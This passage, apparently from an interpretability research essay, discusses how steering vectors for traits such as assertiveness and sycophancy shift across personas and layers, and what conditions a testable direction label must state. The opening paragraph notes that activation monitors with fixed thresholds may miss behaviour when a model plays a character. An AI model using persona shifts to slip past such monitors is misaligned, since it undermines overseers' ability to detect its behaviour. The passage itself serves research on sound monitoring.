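This matters for monitoring. Suppose greater assertiveness moves the model's activations along (1, 0) when it is the assistant and along (0.6, 0.8) when it plays a pirate. If the pirate's activation moves by 1, its projection onto the assistant's vector rises by only 0.6. A fixed alarm threshold could then miss behaviour in the pirate that it would catch in the assistant. Lu and colleagues describe models as only loosely tied to their assistant persona, so a developer can't assume that the model will stay in the character for which the vector was made.

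The result has at least two explanations. The model may represent assertiveness differently in each persona, or it may represent it the same way while each persona expresses it differently. An assertive pirate shouts and an assertive nurse gives firm instructions, so only the pirate's difference in means would include shouting. A researcher could separate these explanations by running the model on the same assertive and unassertive answers under each persona's prompt, which would keep the wording of the answers constant. It would also help to measure how much a single persona's vector changes when only the prompt wording changes, because Braun found that wording alone can change a vector's direction.

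Ma and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their personality grades stayed stable when they varied the role-play prompts. But a grade can stay the same when the vector changes from one persona to another, if both ends of the grading scale move along with the model's neutral answers.

### What a testable label includes

The claim "This is the sycophancy direction" is hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure on the wrong layer or an unsuitable prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that steering effects depend on the layer, the strength, and how the researcher samples and normalises. A testable label therefore has to state the conditions under which it should hold. The table lists these conditions for the "sycophancy" vector that Perin and colleagues made in Qwen.

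| Condition | In this case | A test of whether the label holds more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Repeat the recipe in another model |
| Layer | 20 | Steer and take readings at nearby layers |
| Strength | The chosen value out of five | Look for new effects at other strengths |
| Context | Answers as the default assistant | Use the same vector while the model plays other characters |
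| Contrast | Answers under instructions for and against sycophancy | Compare warm answers that are not sycophantic |

The layer may matter less for some labels than for others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. But most of Kocielnik and colleagues' risk vectors changed almost completely within eight layers. The two results are compatible, because a direction can keep its meaning across layers while the model uses different directions for risk at different layers.

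A label should also specify whether it describes what activates a direction or what the direction does, since the two can differ, as they did for the "sad news" feature. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" to the output for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The name does not appear in an automated description of when the neuron activates.

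Stating conditions doesn't make a label arbitrary. Water boils at 100 degrees only at a particular air pressure, but a cook at sea level can leave that out. Similarly, a researcher can drop a condition once tests show that it makes no difference. A label that needed no conditions would be close to what people usually mean by "the sycophancy direction".

More than one word may still fit a direction. If "sycophantic" and "ingratiating" lead to the same predictions in every test, a researcher can use either. But the choice between "sycophantic" and "warm" matters, because a kind answer that corrects the user's mistake should have a low reading if the direction tracks sycophancy and a high reading if it tracks warmth.
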